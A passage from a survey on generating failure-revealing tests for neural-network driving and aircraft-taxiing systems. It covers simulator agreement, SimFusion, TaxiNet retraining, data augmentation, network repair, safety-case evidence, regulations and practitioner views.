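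Another check is to rerun the same scenario with a better controller. Dreossi and colleagues did this with their imaginary perfect network, and Biagiola and Tonella did it with agents that they had trained further. If the better controller succeeds, the failure was avoidable, but if it also fails, an even better one might still have succeeded.

### Agreement between simulators

A failure that occurs in two independently built simulators is less likely to come from a fault in one of them. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) generated roads for a lane-keeping network in two general-purpose simulators and prioritized failures that occurred in both. The combined results predicted the network's failures on a digital twin (a simulator built to match one particular vehicle) better than either simulator's results alone. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) objects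 that the earlier paper's search evaluated each test on only one simulator, so it could spend its time developing flaky tests.

Requiring two simulators to agree removes false alarms but makes the tester miss more real failures. Suppose each simulator reproduces 80% of real failures and wrongly reports a failure in 10% of safe tests, and that their errors are independent. Both wrongly report a failure in 1% of safe tests, but both reproduce only 64% of real failures, so the tester misses 36% instead of 20%. False alarms fall much less if the simulators share an error, such as the same unrealistic model of tyre grip.

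### Running a cheap simulator first

Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, use agreement to save time. Their tool, SimFusion, combines a fast, simplified simulator with a slower, more detailed one:

1. It runs a sample of scenarios in both simulators and records whether the verdicts agree.
2. It trains a classifier to predict agreement from a scenario's parameters.
3. A genetic algorithm proposes new scenarios. If the classifier's score for agreement is above 0.8, SimFusion uses the fast simulator, and otherwise the detailed one.
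4. The researchers check failures from the fast simulator in the detailed one before counting them.

They tested two driving programs, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX. The two simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one program and 62.3% for the other, mostly because the scenario passed in both. The published details conflict over which program had which rate. On any reading, at most about a quarter of the scenarios that failed in the detailed simulator also failed in the fast one, so keeping only the failures that occurred in both would have discarded most of those found in the detailed simulator.

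The table gives the average number of failures found per search, all of which were confirmed in the detailed simulator. The surrogate method predicts scores and runs the detailed simulator only when a prediction is too uncertain to determine the verdict.

| Method | Autoware Mini, crossing pedestrian | Autoware Mini, car cutting in | FrenetiX, motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast simulator only | 17 | 0 | 6 |
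| Detailed simulator only | 76 | 129 | 16 |
| Surrogate | 164 | 88 | 37 |
| SimFusion | 247 | 177 | 44 |

Across the three scenarios, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the search that used only the detailed simulator, with 31% fewer runs of that simulator. It also found more clusters of similar failures in each scenario.

Sorokin and colleagues credit these gains to predicting whether the simulators will agree, but their control experiment suggests that this explains only part of them. SimFusion found 17% more failures for Autoware Mini, and 22% more for FrenetiX, than a version that chose between the simulators at random. For FrenetiX, that implies random choice found about 36 failures, compared with 16 for the detailed simulator alone. Saved time can't explain all of the gains either, because in the scenario where a car cut in, SimFusion ran slightly fewer tests than the search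 that used only the detailed simulator.

Collecting the training data for Autoware Mini took 7.4 hours. Spread over six searches, this raises the time per failure in the pedestrian scenario from 44 to 62 seconds. If a tester ran only one search, it would be about 152 seconds, slightly more than the 142 seconds needed with the detailed simulator alone. The method therefore saves time only when testers reuse the classifier.

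SimFusion also misses failures when the fast simulator wrongly passes a test. In a sample of tests that had passed in the fast simulator, 20% of those from the pedestrian scenario and 16% of those for FrenetiX failed in the detailed simulator. SimFusion sent about 170 pedestrian tests per search to the fast simulator, so it may have missed up to 34 failures while finding 247.

Sorokin and colleagues used CARLA and BeamNG as the detailed simulators. Amini and colleagues had found flaky tests in both, but Sorokin and colleagues saw little flakiness in preliminary runs. The two driving programs they tested also run on full-size research vehicles, but they did not repeat any of the failures on those vehicles.

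## How do generated tests enter verification and validation?

Engineers can use realistic failures to correct a system, and test results as evidence of whether it is safe enough. These uses conflict, because a network trained on a test may pass it without handling similar situations any better. Work on TaxiNet, an aircraft-taxiing system, shows both uses.

### From a requirement to a retrained network

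TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it is pointing. A handwritten controller turns these estimates into steering commands. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested TaxiNet in a flight simulator with the VerifAI toolkit (*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, 2020). VerifAI combines falsification with tools for analysing counterexamples and generating new training data (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, *VERIFAI*, 2019).

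Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Many tests started further away than that, so the researchers used a weaker requirement for them. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first ten seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

A Scenic program defined the permitted tests. Each test set a time between 6 am and 6 pm, one of six cloud types and an amount of rain, with rain allowed only under clouds that could produce it. The aircraft started up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline, up to 2,000 metres along the runway and up to 30 degrees off course. The researchers chose these ranges so that the aircraft could always reach the centreline in time, which made every failure avoidable.

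Random sampling was enough to find failures. In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the weaker requirement only 55% of the time, and in 9% of runs the aircraft left the runway completely. VerifAI recorded the parameters and robustness score of every run in a table. It can also group failures automatically, but with only six parameters, the researchers could find the patterns by plotting the score against each one.

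| Pattern | Cause |
|---|---|
| The aircraft consistently failed to follow the centreline in the early morning | Dim light |
| It veered off the runway when it started 1,350 to 1,500 metres along it | A second runway crosses there and interrupts the markings |
| Its performance was erratic on clear afternoons | The aircraft's own shadow moves across the picture |

The shadow was only a suspected cause at first, since the images from clear afternoons were bright and sharp. To check, the researchers ran clear-sky tests at evenly spaced times, once normally and once with shadows switched off in the simulator. The erratic results disappeared without shadows. The researchers also reran the counterexamples with the true position and angle in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft then met the requirement every time, so the network, not the controller, had caused all the failures.

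They then trained new networks on sets of pictures as large as the original set and tested them in the same way.

| Training pictures | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random draws from the Scenic program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread draws from the Scenic program | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra emphasis on the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

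Most of the improvement came from more varied pictures. The random and evenly spread sets removed the problems with time of day and clouds without concentrating on any failures. Using knowledge of particular failures raised the success rate only from 83% to 86%. Even then, the aircraft typically strayed several metres from the centreline near the intersection, and it did worse than before on the rest of the runway. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is clearly too high for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet was a prototype that nobody intended to deploy.

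### Does training on failures help with other cases?

Fremont and colleagues also compared the effects of training on failures and on ordinary pictures. They took the network that met the requirement in 82% of runs and trained it further with 20% more pictures. Extra random pictures raised the figure to 85%. Pictures resembling failures found by a search left it at 82%, and pictures of the intersection alone lowered it to 73%. The search had concentrated on the same part of the runway, with about 79% of its starting positions between 1,400 and 1,600 metres. Too many pictures of one place probably made the network worse elsewhere. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, so a difference of three points could be luck, but a drop of nine points is less likely to be.

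*Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study of a network that detects cars, reported more favourable results. It used a program that placed pictures of cars on road backgrounds, so the program could label each new picture automatically. On ordinary test pictures, the network's precision and recall were both 98%. The researchers then collected 1,500 pictures on which the network did badly, added half to its 1,500 training pictures and kept the other half for testing. They did this separately for four sampling methods. The table shows results for three of them on a test set that mixes failures from all four.

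| Pictures added to the training set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 76% |
| Cropped, flipped or blurred copies of training pictures | 70% | 81% |
| Failures found by random sampling | 77% | 88% |
| Failures found by evenly spread sampling | 80% | 88% |
| Failures found by the cross-entropy method | 78% | 79% |

The retrained networks were not trained on the test pictures, so the improvement extended beyond the failures used for training. But the original network had got every test picture wrong, and almost any retrained network would do somewhat better on such a set. This choice of test pictures doesn't explain why adding failures helped more than adding altered copies. A more likely explanation is that the failures were new pictures, while the copies showed scenes already used in training. Dreossi and colleagues did not try adding 750 ordinary new pictures, the kind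 of addition that worked best for TaxiNet.

They also repeated the cycle of finding failures and retraining. Precision on newly found failures was 59% after the first retraining and 53% after the second, so each correction left other weaknesses. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not fall. The first round took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50 hours.

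Dreossi and colleagues call this growing effort an informal measure of assurance. It may be a slightly stronger measure than that here, because they sampled at random, so the search time reflects the failure rate. If each round collected the same number of failures and tested samples at the same speed, the failure rate had fallen to about a quarter of its original value by the third round. With a guided search, a longer search time could mean only that the search method worked less well on the new network.

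Grouping the failures reduced the number of pictures needed for retraining. The researchers recorded features such as brightness, background and car model in a table and looked for recurring combinations. Sampling only from those combinations produced 329 failures in 10,000 pictures, compared with 103 for random sampling. Retraining on 250 pictures chosen this way gave about the same precision and recall on the mixed test set as retraining on 750 random failures.

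*Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) presents GenBo, which searches for failures on a track that a driving network can already complete. GenBo changes the car's position, speed and direction in small steps until the network fails. It then narrows the search to two nearly identical starting states, one where the network keeps the car in its lane and one where it doesn't. An autopilot that knows the exact shape of the track drives on from the failing state, and the camera images and steering angles from that drive are added to the training data.

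Biagiola and Tonella retrained two versions of a steering network and tested them on eight other tracks. The average success rate rose from 9% to 33% for one version and from 19% to 33% for the other. The largest relative improvement was on a single track, where success rose from 1% to 16%. Each version's success rate stayed at 1% or below on four of the eight tracks.

For comparison, they retrained the networks on cases from an evolutionary search. This raised the second version's average success rate only from 19% to 20%, but the search had supplied far less training data than GenBo. It had found fewer than one pair of states per run for that version, while GenBo had found about six. Results on single tracks also varied widely. After retraining on the search's cases, success fell from 56% to almost zero on one track and rose from zero to 41% on another, so part of GenBo's improvement on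 any one track may be chance. As in the car-detection study, nobody checked whether the same amount of ordinary new driving data would have helped as much.

Attempts to correct networks in other ways have had modest results. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 methods on five image datasets under the same conditions. Methods that adjust the whole network, mostly by retraining, raised accuracy by an average of 0.17%. Methods that change selected layers lowered it by 0.5%, and those that change selected neurons lowered it by 1.0%.

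They also found that no method was both the best at correcting errors and able to preserve everything else. Apricot reduced the success of adversarial attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs by about two thirds, but 5.4% of the test pictures went from being classified correctly to incorrectly. NeuRecover changes only a few of a network's weights to avoid disturbing cases that already work, but in the tests by You and colleagues it still lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.2% to 85.8%. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) presents a simplified version of NeuRecover as an alternative to retraining, which does not always correct the intended defects.

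All these figures come from samples, so they cannot show whether a correction removed every failure of a given kind. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) uses tasks with few enough permitted inputs to check them all. On one task, retraining with targeted examples removed all 42 failures and left none in any of five networks trained from different random starting points. On a sorting task, the same approach raised the average number of failures from 11 to 15. One of the five sorting networks had no failures, while another had 68.

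### Why a used test stops being independent evidence

Suppose a search finds 200 pictures that a network fails on, and an engineer retrains the network on 100 of them. The retrained network passes 98 of those but only 60 of the other 100. It may have only memorised the pictures it was retrained on, so the 60% measures how far the correction carries over to similar cases.

A test can also lose its independence when it is used to choose between networks, even if none of them trains on it. Suppose an engineer produces 30 retrained versions, runs each on the same 100 tests and keeps the best. If every version would pass 90% of such tests in the long run, the best one will pass about 96 of the 100 by luck. The sorting network without failures came from about 30 exploratory retraining runs, so *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* does not count it as a reliable repair. The check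 for failures covered every input, so the result is sound for that network, but it is weak evidence that retraining the same way would work again.

You et al. point out that some repair methods looked better than they were because their developers had used test data for the repair. Their own study used four separate sets of images for the original training, the repair, the choice between repaired versions and the final test. *Toward Efficient Testing of Graph Neural Networks via Test Input Prioritization* (2025) moves some of its test cases into the training set and, for the same reason, measures improvement on separate data.

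A tester with a simulator can generate new tests after each retraining, which solves part of the problem, but tests from the same generator share its limits. The TaxiNet networks were trained and tested with the same simulator, runway and parameters, so the 86% does not show how the aircraft would perform on a runway with different markings.

Old failures remain useful as regression tests, which engineers repeat after every change to check that a corrected fault has not returned. If a retrained network fails one of these tests, the correction has not worked, but engineers still need new tests of the same kind even if it passes.

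### What a test result can support in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its claims can take different forms, and a test result that disproves one may have little bearing on another.

A single realistic failure refutes any claim that the system always meets a requirement. One bad run disproved the claim that TaxiNet always stays close to the centreline. One bad run would not disprove a claim that it does so in at least 99% of runs, but failures in 45% of 4,000 random runs would.

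The developer can then correct the system or narrow the claim. A narrower claim helps only if the people operating the system can keep to its conditions. For TaxiNet, the claim might exclude the intersection if the pilot always took over before reaching it, but excluding clear afternoons would be less practical for an airline.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose an engineer thinks there is an even chance that a system has a certain kind of failure, and a search for it comes back empty. How much the engineer should change that opinion depends on the search's power, the probability that it would have found the failure if it existed. If r is the engineer's initial probability and d is the power, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the failure exists after all:

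r(1 − d) / (1 − rd)

| Power of the search | Probability that the failure exists after an unsuccessful search |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

Running many simulations does not guarantee a high chance of detecting a failure. For example, ATheNA ran 15,000 simulations in the 2026 falsification contest without finding the full-throttle run that breaks the car's speed limit.

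Engineers can estimate a search's power, the probability that it finds a given fault, by planting known faults and counting how many it finds. If it finds all ten planted faults, its power is at least 74% with 95% confidence, because 0.74 to the power of 10 is about 0.05. The estimate applies only to faults like the planted ones, which may be easier to find than real faults. Failures from earlier versions are more realistic, but those that remain after several corrections are probably harder to find than the earlier ones. Without an estimate of the power, engineers can still report a search that found no failures as a record of effort, but not as a measure of safety. Random tests do not need such an estimate, because the 3/n bound on the failure rate holds wherever the failures lie.

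Coverage claims depend on how the tester defines the space of scenarios. Suppose a scenario has five parameters and the tester divides each into two ranges, such as low and high speed. That gives 32 combinations, which 1,000 tests can easily cover. If the tester divides each parameter into ten ranges instead, there are 100,000 combinations, and the same 1,000 tests cover at most 1% of them.

Coverage figures also leave out anything outside the parameters and ranges the tester chose. If the TaxiNet program had placed the aircraft only on the first 1,000 metres of the runway, the tests could have covered every combination of time, weather and starting angle and still missed the failures at the intersection.

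Starting from an independent list of situations makes the choice less arbitrary. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses 95 types of traffic conflict from a large study of human driving, such as rear-end collisions and turns across another vehicle's path. People label short recordings with the conflicts they contain, and a vision-language model learns to label more of them. A smaller network then learns to predict these labels from data the vehicle's software has already computed, which makes it practical to check large collections of recordings.

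The result shows engineers which conflicts are rare or missing in their data. But a list based on human drivers may leave out mistakes that people seldom make, such as braking for a pedestrian on a poster. Yildiz and colleagues also note that the small network can inherit biases from the vision-language model's labels. If the model wrongly labels a conflict as present, engineers may miss a gap in the tests.

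### What standards and regulators ask for

The main standards for road vehicles treat scenario tests as one part of a wider safety argument. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when no part has broken, such as a neural network missing a pedestrian in a camera image. Under this standard, developers test the known and unknown hazardous scenarios described in the first section and also judge the remaining risk against criteria set in advance. ISO 34502, also from 2022, gives a process for deriving test scenarios for automated driving on motorways, with a competent and careful human driver as the benchmark. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for learned components, including how to manage data and build a safety argument.

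The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued the second edition of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. In it, the agency asks developers to define the conditions in which a learned component will operate and to keep test data independent of training data. In November 2025, it opened a consultation on a first formal proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation.

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must support their safety claims with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. Their test environments, including simulators, must meet strict credibility criteria. The vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human, pose no "unreasonable risk" and remain under monitoring after it goes into use.

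These demands determine how a manufacturer can use generated tests. Under the credibility criteria, a manufacturer cannot rely on passes in simulation without evidence that the simulator is accurate enough for the purpose. Because the system is compared with a human driver, it is important to know whether a collision was avoidable. The manufacturer also cannot establish a level of risk from a collection of hard tests without knowing how often such situations occur.

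Countries voted on identical rules under two international agreements. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the 1958 agreement allows a vehicle approved in one country to be sold in the others, but the 1998 agreement, which the United States, Canada and China use, does not. An official of the UN working party expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027. WAM reported a delay of only about a month, but the January date comes from a named official.

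China is also preparing mandatory national standards for automated driving, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reported in June that the standard had been drafted, was awaiting approval and included standardised test scenarios. Fixed scenarios make vehicles easy to compare, but developers can also train their systems on them. A regulator could keep the test partly independent of that training by publishing the type of scenario but keeping the exact speeds and positions secret until the test.

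### What engineers at a car company thought

Research on generating hard tests does not always fit how companies work. For *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 practitioners at a large car manufacturer. Four of them proposed 12 open questions about testing automated vehicles, and five people then rated the questions from 1 to 5.

The practitioners gave their highest average score, 4.4, to two questions about end-to-end systems, in which one network handles the whole path from sensor data to driving decisions. The questions were how to test such a system and how to argue that the testing is complete. The credibility of simulators came next at 4.2. The question of how to reuse safety evidence when the software changes frequently scored 3.8.

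Song and colleagues searched 1,389 papers and selected 17 that addressed the top two questions. Sixteen of the 17 describe ways to generate critical scenarios. The researchers summarised each paper and asked the practitioners whether the method would be useful to them.

The practitioners considered most of the methods relevant, and the company already used techniques similar to one that estimates the probability of rare failures. They particularly valued a method that calculates the hardest situations a vehicle should still handle, because differences between software versions show most clearly near that limit. They also liked a method that searches for patterns on a pedestrian's clothing that mislead the network, since they had seen pedestrians go undetected because of the colour of their clothes.

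They were more doubtful about MORLOT, the reinforcement-learning method that did no better than random testing in the replication. They found its scenarios hard to interpret and feared that searching only for violations would produce unrealistic situations. They also questioned a method that changes individual pixels, because a real camera might never record such changes.

Other obstacles came mainly from the company's tools. Many of its scenarios were recordings of real drives that engineers could not freely search or modify, and its infrastructure did not yet support large-scale simulation of arbitrary scenarios. Methods with several stages, such as one that generates traffic and then turns it into realistic video, would take a lot of engineering work to connect to the existing tools. The practitioners also wanted a common framework for comparing methods, to tell which were worth this effort.

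These views come from one company, and the practitioners judged summaries of the methods rather than trying them out. But practitioners elsewhere seem to have similar doubts about correcting networks. In an interview study cited by You and colleagues, practitioners avoided repair methods because they distrusted the published evaluations and feared damage to other properties of the network.

Only one of the 17 papers addresses completeness. Its method groups recorded driving by manoeuvre, such as lane changes, and generates plausible variations of each. The practitioners found this highly relevant because they already use real driving data to measure coverage. They did not know how much coverage to aim for, how much they could realistically achieve, or how a coverage figure relates to safety.
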